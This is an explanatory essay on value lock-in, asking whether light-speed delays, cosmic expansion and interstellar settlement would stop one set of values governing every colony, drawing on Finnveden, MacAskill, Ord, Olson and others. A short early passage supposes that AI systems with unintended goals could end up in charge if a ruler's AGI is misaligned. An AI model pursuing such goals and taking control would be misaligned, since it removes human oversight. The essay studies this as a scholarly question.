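# Light-speed limits, space settlement and whether one set of values could govern the whole future

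## Value lock-in and the question of distance

Value lock-in is an event that makes the values of powerful actors very likely to stay within a much narrower range than was possible before. Writers on the long-term future mostly use the term for a possible future in which a government, a company or an AI system gains control of Earth with the help of advanced AI, then uses the same AI to keep its values in force for millions of years. In that time civilization may well spread to other stars, and messages between them would take years or millennia to arrive. Some writers expect such distances to break any ruler's hold. Others think distance makes little difference, since the settlers can take the ruler's values with them.

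### How AI could fix values

No regime has yet come close to locking in its values permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) reviews the usual reasons. Other states invade, as they did Nazi Germany, which Hitler said would last a thousand years and which fell after twelve. Leaders die, and their successors want something else. New technology changes which values are advantageous, as farming did when it packed people together and favoured hierarchy. Armies sometimes change sides. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would let a sufficiently powerful ruler remove most of these problems. AI systems need not age or die. If they also serve as soldiers and police and run the power stations, the regime has no human supporters whose desertion could bring it down.

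In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could lock in its values. It writes a constitution, however complicated, and builds an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, either by letting it run the country or by making every military and police robot obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident destroys them all. The systems that do the daily work have to keep learning, which might cause value drift, a change in an agent's values that its earlier self did not choose and would not endorse. The government therefore keeps the original AGI on file and loads it afresh to check on the others. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts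 of Madison and Hamilton whenever somebody disputes the meaning of the US Constitution.

A lot hangs on that AGI really having the goal its builders meant it to have, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a ruler without rivals would face an easier version of the problem than AI developers do now. Human-level systems would be enough, and the ruler could spend as long as it wanted taking them apart and testing them. They also point out that failure here would probably not bring back the ordinary rise and fall of human governments, because they would then expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge. (Those systems would have values too.)

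They argue that lock-in is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it. They consider their case solid on storing information and holding off rivals, and are less sure about keeping AI systems loyal. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, though they are willing to defend only 20% as a lower bound. MacAskill goes further and thinks it fairly likely that events within present lifetimes will have effects that last this long.

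The ruler in these arguments is usually a *dominant institution*, a body with uncontested military and economic power over the whole civilization. Even a world government that changed its policies after every election would qualify, so long as nobody could overthrow it. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a dominant institution that wanted to stay dominant could probably do so until it met an alien civilization or ran out of usable resources.

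### What counts as lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as key aspects of civilization's future becoming "almost impossible to change". But whether a change is possible depends on whose options one considers. Suppose the world is run by AI systems whose builders made them dislike any change to the constitution. In one sense the constitution is easy to change, because the AI systems have all the power, but they will never change it. Finnveden and colleagues avoid Ord's definition for this reason, and MacAskill makes the same objection with human rulers in mind. For him, the central cases of lock-in include people who shape society to their liking and could change their minds but don't.

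Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by probability. A feature becomes locked in at a given time if there is "notable uncertainty" about its long-run outcome before that time and much less afterward, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial chance. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilizations run their course but cannot predict things like the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born.

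Human extinction is a lock-in event by this definition. In the other example, many independent groups send out waves of space colonists in different directions, and nobody can ever coordinate the whole again. This permanently rules out a common authority but doesn't fix anyone's values.

They define *global value lock-in* separately. It happens at a given time if powerful actors might have ended up adopting many different values before then, but afterward all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Lock-in need not last forever, so it would still count if it ended when Earth's descendants met aliens after a billion years.

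"Global" is slightly misleading here because it refers to every powerful actor in the civilization, wherever that actor lives. The surviving subset can also contain more than one set of values, so two rival sets that outlast all the others and never change would satisfy the definition. *Universal value lock-in* is the stronger condition in which one set of values governs every place that Earth-originating civilization reaches.

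Defining lock-in by probability has drawbacks. As its authors admit, the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time and is still willing to listen. It also does not specify how much uncertainty is "notable". And lock-in may happen gradually over centuries. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses the twenty to secure forty. It eventually has an indefinite hold on power, but did not gain it on any particular day.

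Partly for these reasons, MacAskill prefers to talk about *path-dependence* in the Forethought essay, meaning that a later outcome depends on an earlier event that could have gone differently. His example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). Either country's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country became dominant could still make the long-run future better or worse.

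Path-dependence also matters because the far future could be predictable without anyone having locked it in. Finnveden and colleagues list some views of this kind, including that Darwinian pressure turns all intelligent life into beings that reproduce as much as possible, and that moral reflection eventually leads everyone to the same goal. If either is right, values could end up as uniform as under a dominant institution, without any ruler on Earth having imposed them. Finnveden and colleagues themselves think that society can be stable in many different forms and that early events decide which one it takes.

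### The hinge of history, and leaving Earth

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history", by which he meant that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, finds two worldviews that could support the hypothesis. One is about the risk of extinction. The other he calls the Value Lock-In view: some coming technology, usually AI, will let the people alive at the time keep their values in control of civilization indefinitely. (MacAskill himself, who measures a period by how much good a unit of resources can do in it, thought the hypothesis quite unlikely.)

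Parfit also thought that the danger would ease once people had spread to other planets. This is clearly right for asteroids, since one that hits Earth does not affect Mars, but it is less clear for values. *The Precipice*, quoted on this point in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, lists "permanently locking in bad values" among the risks that are correlated across planets, so if it happens on one planet, it becomes somewhat more likely on the others. Spreading out might even help a would-be ruler, because an institution that keeps copies of its AGI around a hundred stars is much harder to destroy by accident than one that keeps them all on Earth.

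However, distance could threaten a ruler's control. People on a single planet can contact almost anyone else immediately, but MacAskill notes that an interstellar civilization loses this ability because signals take years even between neighbouring stars. Finnveden and colleagues include unauthorized space travel on a short list of things a dominant institution might have to prevent.

Most of these arguments assume that space would be settled by *self-replicating probes*, uncrewed craft that build industry and more probes from the material they find on arrival, rather than by people in ships. SelfAwarePatterns reasonably argues in *The real issues with colonizing space* (2019) that any human colony founded soon would depend on supplies from Earth and would not outlive it by much. Carl Shulman, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), describes the probes as seeds that go from star to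 star and then from galaxy to galaxy, each carrying an AI system and a large store of technical knowledge. MacAskill estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies as well, would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

Nobody has built one, and the energy estimate assumes technology that does not exist. Still, Beckstead (2014) reviewed the literature on space colonization for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and found no book or scientific paper arguing that it is impossible in principle. He also found that the best-informed people generally expect it to become possible.

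Probes that build more probes produce a *settlement wave*, the outward-moving front of first arrivals at unoccupied star systems and galaxies. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models a seed that lands at an "oasis" such as a star and grows a colony, which then launches seeds of its own. As the front moves outward, most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind it.

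### A thousand stars

Suppose that a government controls Earth, has no rivals left, and sends self-replicating probes to a thousand stars before anyone else has launched anything. These assumptions favor the government. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the creation of AGI as only the first of three opportunities for a single actor to set civilization's course, followed by a contest for the Sun's energy and another for the galaxy. The question is whether spreading through space would still prevent universal value lock-in.

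One possibility is that, a million years later, the government's values govern all thousand systems. This is universal value lock-in, and it does not require the systems to look alike. If the constitution does not regulate architecture, one colony can live in towers and another in caves.

Suppose, though, that the constitution says only that every colony must do whatever its residents vote for. All thousand systems would follow the same rule, but their residents might use it to pursue a thousand different things. Finnveden and colleagues include democratic decision-making among the goals that an institution could preserve, so the rule itself can be locked in. But whether one set of values governs everywhere depends on how much the rule leaves open, and a constitution that leaves nearly everything to residents locks in little.

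The thousand systems may instead end up in a *fixed division*, an allocation of star systems among holders of different values that lasts indefinitely. Suppose the government was a coalition of two hostile parties that split the stars before launch, with six hundred going to one and four hundred to the other. A million years later, the border and each side's values are unchanged. The division could also come about later, if the colonies developed separately for ten thousand years and then each colony's values stopped changing. Either way, the range of values has narrowed and stays narrow, so this is value lock-in in the sense of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. It is not universal, because no single set of values governs all thousand systems.

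The remaining possibility is that values keep changing. Somebody who surveyed the systems after one million years and again after two million would find different values, and nobody on Earth at the time of launch could have forecast either set. This could happen even if borders were stable, because a colony's residents could keep their star and still change their minds. The launch may still have locked in the absence of any authority over all the colonies.

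Values can also change for a very long time and then settle into a predictable state. For instance, competition could slowly turn all thousand colonies into the same kind of fast-spreading settler. Their values would then be uniform, but they would not be the government's, and the result would have been the same under a different government.

### Four answers

In a Nautilus article that SelfAwarePatterns summarises, Phil Torres argues that people who spread through space will diversify into different species, which may come to distrust and eventually try to destroy each other. Shulman argues, both on Reflective Disequilibrium and with Finnveden and Riedel, that probes can carry their senders' values without decay, so colonies too far apart to talk can still want the same things. Hanson argues that if colonies are varied and independent enough, the ones that travel fastest come to dominate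 the frontier, and competition eventually determines the colonists' values. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely.

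## How far light-speed limits separate settlements

No message can travel faster than light, so an order from Earth takes at least one year to arrive for every light-year it travels. Most arguments that distance will free the colonies start from this fact, often without distinguishing between three quite different situations.

Two settlements separated by a *delay* can talk, but each has to wait for the other's answer. With *one-way contact*, one settlement can get a message to the other but can never receive a reply to it. Under *causal separation*, no signal from either settlement can ever reach the other.

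A government that faces only a delay can find out that a colony has rebelled and eventually respond, even if that takes a hundred thousand years. If it has only one-way contact, it can send orders but will never learn whether anyone obeyed them, and if it is causally separated from the colony, it cannot send orders at all.

### Waiting for an answer

The table below gives the shortest possible time between asking a question from Earth and hearing the answer. The figure for Mars varies because both planets move. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) gives the Milky Way's diameter as 87,400 light-years and puts the Sun 27,000 light-years from the center, so the far edge is about 71,000 light-years away.

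| Place | Distance from Earth | Question to answer | The same wait for a mind 1,000 times faster | The same wait for a mind 1,000 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 light-minutes | 6 to 45 minutes | 4 days to a month | under 3 seconds |
| Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system | a little over 4 light-years | almost 9 years | almost 9,000 years | about 3 days |
| Far edge of the Milky Way | 71,000 light-years | 140,000 years | 140 million years | 140 years |
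| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 5 billion years | 5,000 years |

How long a wait feels depends on how fast the minds at each end are running. Nobody knows how fast future minds will think, but if AI systems run 1,000 times faster than people, a nine-year exchange lasts 9,000 subjective years, which is longer than recorded history. Even on Earth, a signal to the opposite side of the planet and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, and such a mind would experience that as more than two minutes. For a civilization of fast minds, then, the galaxy is in effect a thousand times bigger. (Whether colonists would actually change much during the wait is a separate question.)

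Minds could also run slower, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, describes why a patient civilization might want this. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. Its background radiation is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will reach a floor of 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A civilization that wanted as much computation as possible from its energy would therefore wait a very long time and then compute extremely slowly, so that its machines could cool after each step. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may not work at such temperatures, and notes that Bennett, Hanson and Riedel have questioned how useful the strategy is. A civilization that did live this way would find a delay of 140,000 years short.

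Thinking more slowly would make the delays between messages seem shorter, but only if every settlement did it. If Earth's government thinks slowly and a colony doesn't, the colony will go through a great deal of history between one message and the next.

Reiss and Feng's proposal has the same problem. It concerns flesh-and-blood people with limited lifespans, and it relies on time dilation, the slowing of a clock that moves at close to the speed of light or sits deep in a strong gravitational field. Carl Sagan calculated that a ship accelerating at about the strength of Earth's gravity could reach the center of the galaxy in 21 years of ship time. But by the time the crew came home, tens of thousands of years would have passed there and everyone they knew would be dead. Reiss and Feng suggest putting the entire civilization on such ships, so that nobody is left at home to grow old.

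In the main design, ships accelerate for the first half of each trip and brake for the second half, then meet at agreed points about 20,000 light-years apart, where passengers can change ships. Clocks on board run up to 10,000 times slow. For passengers, a trip takes about 20 years, and travelling a distance equal to the galaxy's diameter takes about a century. A smaller version would orbit the black hole at the center of the Milky Way. People could tolerate a slowdown of about 100 times there, and about a million stars lie within 100 light-years.

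Time dilation makes the people on board age less while they wait, but it doesn't get a message to its destination any sooner. A trip between two meeting points takes at least 20,000 years as measured on a planet. Clocks on board run 10,000 times slower at top speed, but the average over a whole trip is closer to 1,000, so passengers who thought 1,000 times faster than people do would lose the benefit entirely. An AI system could get the same benefit much more easily by switching itself off until the reply was due.

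The scheme might make a ruler's position worse. Reiss and Feng suggest that a ring of black holes could bend the ships' paths into a permanent loop and serve as the seat of a central authority, a "galactic empire". But they warn that at full speed, passengers on an approaching ship would see humanity go from hunting and gathering to spaceflight in about a year. The empire's rulers would have very little time to react to a colony where time had passed at the normal rate. The ships are also fragile, because hitting a 100-kilogram object at that speed would release roughly as much energy as the Chicxulub impact that killed the dinosaurs.

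### How galaxies go out of reach

Settlements can become causally separated because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If space did not expand, light-speed limits would delay messages between any two settlements but never stop them, however far apart the settlements were.

It helps to imagine a map that shows where every distant galaxy is today. As the universe expands, the real distances all grow by the same factor, which cosmologists call the scale factor and write as *a*(*t*). It is 1 today. When it reaches 2, a gap of one light-year on the map will have become two light-years of real space. Light still crosses one real light-year every year, so on the map it will advance by only half a light-year. In general it advances 1/*a*(*t*) light-years per year, and the total distance on the map that a signal sent now can ever cover is

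*D* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), taken from now to the infinite future,

where *c* is the speed of light.

In the standard cosmological model, dark energy (an unknown form of energy that fills space evenly) keeps the expansion accelerating, and distances eventually double every 12 billion years. In each of those periods, light covers half as much of the map as in the one before. A half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never adds up to more than one, and in the same way the total distance the signal covers on the map never exceeds a certain limit. Ord puts this limit, called the *event horizon*, at 16.5 billion light-years. If the expansion were slowing down, the total would grow without limit, and the signal would eventually reach every galaxy.

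The sphere inside it is the *reachable universe* (Ord calls it the affectable universe), the region that a probe leaving now at close to the speed of light could eventually reach. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the region we can observe. We can still see the others because the light reaching us left them long ago. According to the chapter on expansion in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures like the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed the horizon, and we will never see them as they are now.

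The horizon is somewhat farther away than the distance at which galaxies start to recede faster than light, which is about 14.4 billion light-years. This is because expansion also carries light along, so a signal can sometimes catch up with a galaxy that was receding faster than light when the signal set out.

A probe travelling at a constant fraction of the speed of light can cover only that fraction of the distance light could, so at 10% of light speed it can reach only a thousandth of the volume. The expansion of the universe also gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so to keep a constant speed it would have to fire its engines again or travel in many shorter hops.

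On the map, the horizon closes in by about one light-year per year. About three galaxies go out of reach every year, or one part in 5 billion of those still reachable. Ord calculates that waiting a million years before setting out would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years would lose about 20%.

Beyond half the distance to the horizon, or 8.2 billion light-years, contact can only be one-way, because a reply has to travel the same distance back. A message sent from Earth today will reach a galaxy 12 billion light-years away, and one sent from that galaxy today will reach Earth, but neither sender can ever receive a reply.

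All these figures assume that dark energy keeps a constant density. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* mentions hints from 2024, in both supernovae and the large-scale distribution of galaxies, that it may be changing over time. What matters is the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord says that measurements put the ratio within about 10% of this. Anywhere between −1 and −1/3 the expansion would go on accelerating and there would still be a horizon. Above −1/3 there would be no horizon, and settlements in different galaxies would face nothing worse than delay. (Below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, so a lost colony would be a fairly minor concern.)

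### What gravity holds together

Atoms, planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies do not stretch as the universe expands. Ord compares two galaxies held together by gravity to two weights joined by a spring on a rubber sheet. If the spring is strong enough, the weights stay the same distance apart however far the sheet stretches.

How strong does the pull have to be? Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, worked out a simple test for a small body that is currently moving along with the general expansion. It will stay bound to a large object if

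*M* > 3*r*³,

where *M* is the object's mass in trillions of Suns and *r* is the distance in megaparsecs, each of which is 3.26 million light-years. A galaxy of a trillion Suns can therefore hold on to things about 0.7 megaparsecs away, or a little over 2 million light-years. Bodies that gravity has already slowed down can stay bound from somewhat farther out.

The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, about 55 galaxies, including Andromeda, that will stay together and eventually merge. The nearest large cluster, Virgo, is about 50 million light-years away, and by Busha and colleagues' test its mass is too small by a factor of about 100 to hold the Local Group. The Local Group is currently drifting toward Virgo, which could make this simple test too pessimistic, so Nagamine and Loeb checked it in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* with a simulation that started from the observed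 arrangement of nearby galaxies. The Local Group moved part of the way toward Virgo on the simulation's map, but expansion then pulled the two apart.

The rest of the universe will disappear gradually. According to *The expanding universe* (2017), everything now more than 92 million light-years away will be beyond the horizon by the time the universe is 100 billion years old. Nagamine and Loeb estimate that Virgo will cross the horizon about 88 billion years from now. Ord estimates that the Local Group will be completely isolated after about 150 billion years, and Busha and colleagues estimate 175 billion. Other groups and clusters will become isolated at around the same time, each with only what gravity has kept near it.

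That leaves plenty of time to settle other galaxies first. A wave of probes travelling at a constant speed close to that of light could reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. But many colonies would be out of contact with home from the start.

### How much conversation each region gets

In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), the physicist S. Jay Olson calculated how many messages each colony could exchange with the galaxy it came from. He assumes that settlement spreads in all directions at a constant speed on the map and never runs into aliens.

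His method is to treat the distance to the horizon, which he puts at 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget. Anything that takes time uses up the distance that light could have traveled in the meantime. Suppose a probe travels at a fraction *v* of the speed of light to a galaxy at distance *R*. The journey uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, and each signal between the colony and home then uses up another *R*. If there is just enough time for *n* signals, then

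*R*/*v* + *nR* = 16.6 billion light-years.

Here *n* counts single signals, starting with the colony's first report, so a report and the reply to it make two.

If the probes travel at almost the speed of light, a colony can send a signal home only if it lies within half the maximum distance, because the outward journey and the signal together can't cover more than that maximum. That region contains an eighth of the total volume, so colonies in the other seven-eighths can never send a signal that reaches home. To get a reply as well, a colony must lie within a third of the maximum distance, which leaves one twenty-seventh of the volume.

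Slower waves keep a larger share of their colonies in touch. The shares below follow from Olson's formula:

| Speed of the settlement wave | Farthest distance settled | Can never signal home | Can signal home but never get a reply | Can get at least one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1.7 billion light-years | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| 20% | 3.3 billion | 42% | 21% | 36% |
| 50% | 8.3 billion | 70% | 17% | 13% |
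| Close to 100% | 16.6 billion | 88% | 9% | 4% |

At about 26% of light speed, exactly half the final volume is out of touch.

Expanding slowly would not help a government keep control. The farthest colony that can report home is about 1.5 billion light-years away if probes travel at 10% of light speed, and 8.3 billion if they travel near light speed. Faster probes arrive earlier and leave more time to exchange messages, so fast expansion produces more colonies at every level of contact with home. It also leaves a larger share of colonies silent, because it settles a huge region that slow probes would never reach.

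Olson compares settling that outer region, as seen from the home galaxy, to settling the inside of a black hole. By the time colonists arrive, no new signal can pass in either direction, but messages that home sent earlier are still on their way. A colony 12 billion light-years out could go on receiving whatever home transmits during the next 5 billion years or so. To its residents, events at home would appear to slow down as they approached a final date, and the signal would keep getting fainter. A ruler could therefore keep sending instructions to people who could never reply, as long as it started early and the colonists had good enough receivers.

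The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would want resources from far away, for example to run more calculations or build stronger defenses. Olson replies that this reason doesn't apply beyond the distance from which nothing can return home. He expects expansion to continue past that distance if the settlers of each new galaxy have their own reasons to settle the next one. Someone on Earth might also care about what happens in those galaxies for its own sake, much as people care about descendants they will never meet.

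Settlements in nearby galaxies could exchange many signals. Olson estimates an upper limit of about 2,770 between the Milky Way and NGC 300, a galaxy about 6 million light-years away that lies just outside the Local Group. The limit is about 1,510 for the IC 342 group, at 11 million light-years, and about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million. These limits are the same for fast and slow minds because they depend only on distance and the expansion of the universe. However, the wait between messages would feel longer to fast minds, and very slow minds might not finish their replies before expansion made contact impossible.

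Within the Local Group, the expansion of the universe doesn't limit contact between settlements. Sending a message across the Milky Way and getting a reply takes at most about 175,000 years. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so there is time for more than five million such exchanges every trillion years. Earth can therefore always send orders to any colony in the galaxy and hear back. If a colony does slip out of Earth's control, the cause will be something that happens while messages are in transit.

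## The case that distant colonies will diverge

Many writers on space settlement expect a great deal to happen in that time. Their argument that no single set of values could hold everywhere has three premises:

1. Civilization will spread to many star systems that are far apart.
2. At such distances, no central authority can rule.
3. Colonies without a central ruler will change, and will change in different ways.

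If all three are true, universal value lock-in will not happen, no matter who controlled Earth when the first probes left. The argument is older than the current worry about AI, and most people who have made it were thinking of human colonists.

### From Clarke to the interstellar Napoleon

Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer who proposed communications satellites in 1945, wrote an essay in the early 1960s called *We'll Never Conquer Space*. A chapter of his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962) opens with nearly the same words. *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) transcribes long extracts from the book.

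Clarke thought that delays within the Solar System would prevent conversation but still allow government. He estimated that messages between Earth, Mars and Venus would take at most twenty minutes, too little "to interfere seriously with commerce or administration". But on a scale where the nearest planet is five feet away, the nearest star is a thousand miles away. Clarke still expected people to cross that distance. By the time our species is twice its present age, he wrote, it may have formed more separate societies than there have ever been human beings, and Earth's archivists will have lost track of most of them.

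Clarke blamed this on numbers as well as distance. A directory of every star in the galaxies that telescopes could then see would have 10²⁰ entries and more pages than all the books ever printed, so a government might lose track of its colonies even if people could travel anywhere instantly. But a colony it lost track of could still share its values. Clarke compared the future human race to ants, whose colonies know nothing of each other, yet ant colonies of the same species live in much the same way wherever they are.

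The astronomers Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) give a more exact version of the argument in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, in discussing why nobody has found any aliens. Popular explanations assume that all aliens behave the same way, perhaps because they dislike travel or always blow themselves up. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart objected that a dislike of travel might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but they could have changed their minds a thousand years later. To explain why nobody has come, the behavior would have to hold for every species at every time.

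Wright and colleagues call this mistake the "monocultural fallacy" and think people also make it about single species. They note that European culture before the fifteenth century had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, but a subculture within Europe still did so twice. The same objection applies to universal value lock-in, because a single colony with different values would break it.

Their case that civilization will spread widely assumes very modest technology. The ships travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, about as fast as today's interplanetary probes, and can go no farther than 33 light-years. Each colony launches one every 10,000 years. Most of the spread comes from the motion of the stars, which move past each other about as fast as the ships travel. New stars keep drifting within range, and the colonies spread like a gas mixing, filling the whole galaxy in 100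 million to a billion years. An empire would have trouble holding together for that long, because its provinces would drift apart and end up scattered among everyone else's.

Wright and colleagues argue that a shared culture depends on people coordinating with each other, which is harder when messages are slow and troops are hard to send. European powers kept control of some colonies only by sending military forces long distances at great expense. Wright and colleagues think even this would fail between stars once messages took a substantial part of a lifetime, or much longer than cultures take to change. An "interstellar Napoleon" could not hope to rule beyond one light-lifetime, the distance light travels in a lifetime.

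They call what would exist instead a *supercivilization*, a large number of separate civilizations with different cultures, whose common features come from their common origin. Their model for it is the first human migrations out of Africa, when tribes on foot could pass on news only by word of mouth. (With faster-than-light communication, they add, someone could rule the galaxy from the White House.)

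A ruler who lives 80 years has a light-lifetime of 80 light-years. A sphere with that radius would hold about 8,600 stars, based on the galactic density of 0.004 stars per cubic light-year given by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight. The limit also grows with the ruler's lifespan. A ruler who lived for a million years would have a light-lifetime more than ten times the width of the Milky Way. If cultures took millions of years to change, messages would easily keep up with them. The limit on central rule therefore depends partly on how fast colonies change, which the third premise is supposed to establish.

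Wright and colleagues give a better reason to doubt central rule when they discuss "berserkers", fictional machines that copy themselves and destroy life across the galaxy. They argue that by the time the machines reached the far side of the galaxy, colonies there would have had millions of years to improve their technology. A government that wanted to punish a rebel colony would face the same problem. If the colony were 50,000 light-years away, news of the rebellion would take 50,000 years to reach the government, and a fleet would take at least as long to arrive, so the rebels would have at least 100,000 years to prepare. The delay would matter less if both sides already had the best weapons that physics allows, because the colony could then use the time to build fortifications but not to invent better weapons.

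Crawford (2015), in *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, is less certain. He writes that the distances suggest any attempt to unite the colonies politically would be hopeless, but he asks whether this is "necessarily so" and, if it is, whether anarchy between the stars is inevitable. Even if every colony started as a liberal democracy, he adds, some might slide into dictatorship or break up into warring states. He asks whether anyone could take steps to prevent this, or whether colonial independence should be "sacrosanct". Protecting democracy conflicts with protecting independence, because an institution strong enough to keep a distant colony democratic would already have a good deal of control over its values.

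Crawford hopes the colonies will differ and considers this one of the best reasons to settle other stars, though a would-be ruler of the galaxy would see it as a failure. He is answering the political philosopher Francis Fukuyama, who argued that the world is becoming more alike and that "the end of history" would be a very sad time. Crawford replies that settling other stars would make room for what John Stuart Mill called "different experiments of living".

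### How values could come apart

People who leave home are rarely a fair sample of those who stay. The Europeans who founded colonies in the Americas and Australia were few compared with the populations they left, as Wright and colleagues point out, and went for a variety of social and political reasons. Even choosing colonists by lottery would distort things. Suppose that one person in a hundred on Earth holds a certain view, and 50 people drawn at random board a ship. There is about a 60% chance that none of them holds it. Centauri Dreams describes crewed colony ships as closed systems that could not bring in new genes on the way. (New opinions could at least arrive by radio.)

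The distortion can also build up, because colonies found more colonies. If each hop covers ten light-years, reaching the far edge of the Milky Way takes about 7,000 successive foundings. But this mechanism depends on who picks the founders. A government that controlled the launches could choose colonists for their loyalty or send uncrewed probes.

Local conditions could change a colony's values after it is founded. In a sealed habitat, for example, whoever runs the air supply has power over everyone else, and people there might come to value obedience more than people who can move away do. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has warned of tyranny beyond Earth. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, argues that new institutions could reduce the risk. Local conditions should matter less as technology improves, because a civilization that can build any habitat it likes can build the same one around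 every star, and colonies of machines would not depend on an air supply.

Values can change without anyone changing their mind, because the old die and the young hold slightly different views. Parents and schools pass on most of a society's values but never all of them. If a generation lasts 30 years, this incomplete transfer happens more than 3,000 times in 100,000 years. Colonists who never died could avoid the problem, although their own views might still change over time.

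Some colonies will also learn things that others do not know. Crawford argues that for the vast majority of planets, telescopes will not be able to show whether anything lives there, so someone will have to go and look. A colony that finds native life has to decide whether it may settle the planet, since settling it could prevent intelligent beings from ever evolving there. Everyone else can treat the question as theoretical. The colony might choose an answer and build its institutions around it tens of thousands of years before news of the discovery crosses the galaxy. But any colony can make discoveries in mathematics and physics, so those should cause only temporary disagreement, unless it makes a permanent difference who learned what first.

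Finally, colonies can disagree about a text they all accept. Suppose every colony leaves with the same constitution, which gives each resident one vote, and someone later makes ten thousand copies of her own mind. One colony might rule that the copies are ten thousand residents, and another that they are one. Both would be following the constitution as they understand it, and both would treat their ruling as a precedent. They could ask Earth, but a colony at the far edge of the galaxy would wait 140,000 years for an answer. MacAskill imagines an AGI as the constitution's guardian, and a colony that carried its own copy of that AGI could ask it instead.

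### How steady a colony would have to be

Nobody can measure how fast the values of future colonies will change, but it is easy to work out what a given rate would imply. Suppose that a colony has the same chance *p* of a lasting change in its governing values in every period of a thousand years. The chance that it gets through *n* such periods unchanged is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a colony has a 1% chance of a lasting change in its values every thousand years, its chance of being unchanged after 100,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After a million years it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Such a colony would be very steady by human standards, with about one chance in 3,300 of a lasting change in each generation.

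| Chance of a lasting change per thousand years | Unchanged after 100,000 years | After a million years | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

For 90% of colonies to be unchanged after a billion years, each colony's chance of changing has to be about one in ten million per thousand years. At that rate, about 95 out of a thousand colonies would have changed. Universal value lock-in would require a lower rate, because every colony has to stay the same. A 90% chance that none of the thousand had changed would require a rate of about one in ten billion per thousand years, assuming that a change in one colony does not make a change in another more likely. But someone who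 cared about how most of the galaxy turned out might be quite happy with 905 unchanged colonies out of a thousand.

Faster settlement would leave less time for values to change. Probes travelling at almost the speed of light could cross the galaxy in under 100,000 years, and at a rate of 1%, more than a third of the earliest colonies would still have their original values when the last ones were founded. With the slow ships that Wright and colleagues describe, almost none would.

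All of this assumes that a colony is as likely to change in its millionth millennium as in its first. It might instead become more secure as it ages, like MacAskill's government that uses each secure period to arrange a longer one. Suppose the chance of change is 1% in the first thousand years, 1% in the second thousand, 1% over the next two thousand, and so on, with the period doubling each time. A billion years takes only about 20 doublings, so the colony has about an 81% chance of lasting that long unchanged. If the risk instead stayed at 1% every thousand years, the colony would almost certainly change within a million years. An argument that colonies will diverge therefore has to show that the risk of change stays high, as well as that early change is likely.

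### Free to change

Independence lets a colony change its values but doesn't give it a reason to. The United States broke away from Britain but kept its language, much of its law and most of its religion.

The historical cases in Wright and colleagues' paper, the tribes that left Africa and the European colonies, all involve mortal humans who had to teach their values to their children. They are good evidence about similar colonists, but much weaker evidence about a colony run by machines that do not die and can check their stored values for copying errors. The idea of a supercivilization even allows for such a colony, because the supercivilization's members share whatever they inherited from their common origin, and Wright and colleagues set no limit on how much that could be.

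Distance stops colonies from changing together. People in touch with each other change too, but they copy each other as they go. Crawford sees a trend toward political and cultural integration on Earth that goes back several centuries. Two colonies on opposite sides of the galaxy could each change no faster than Earth does now and still end up with little in common, because neither would hear about the other's new ideas until long after it had moved on to something else.

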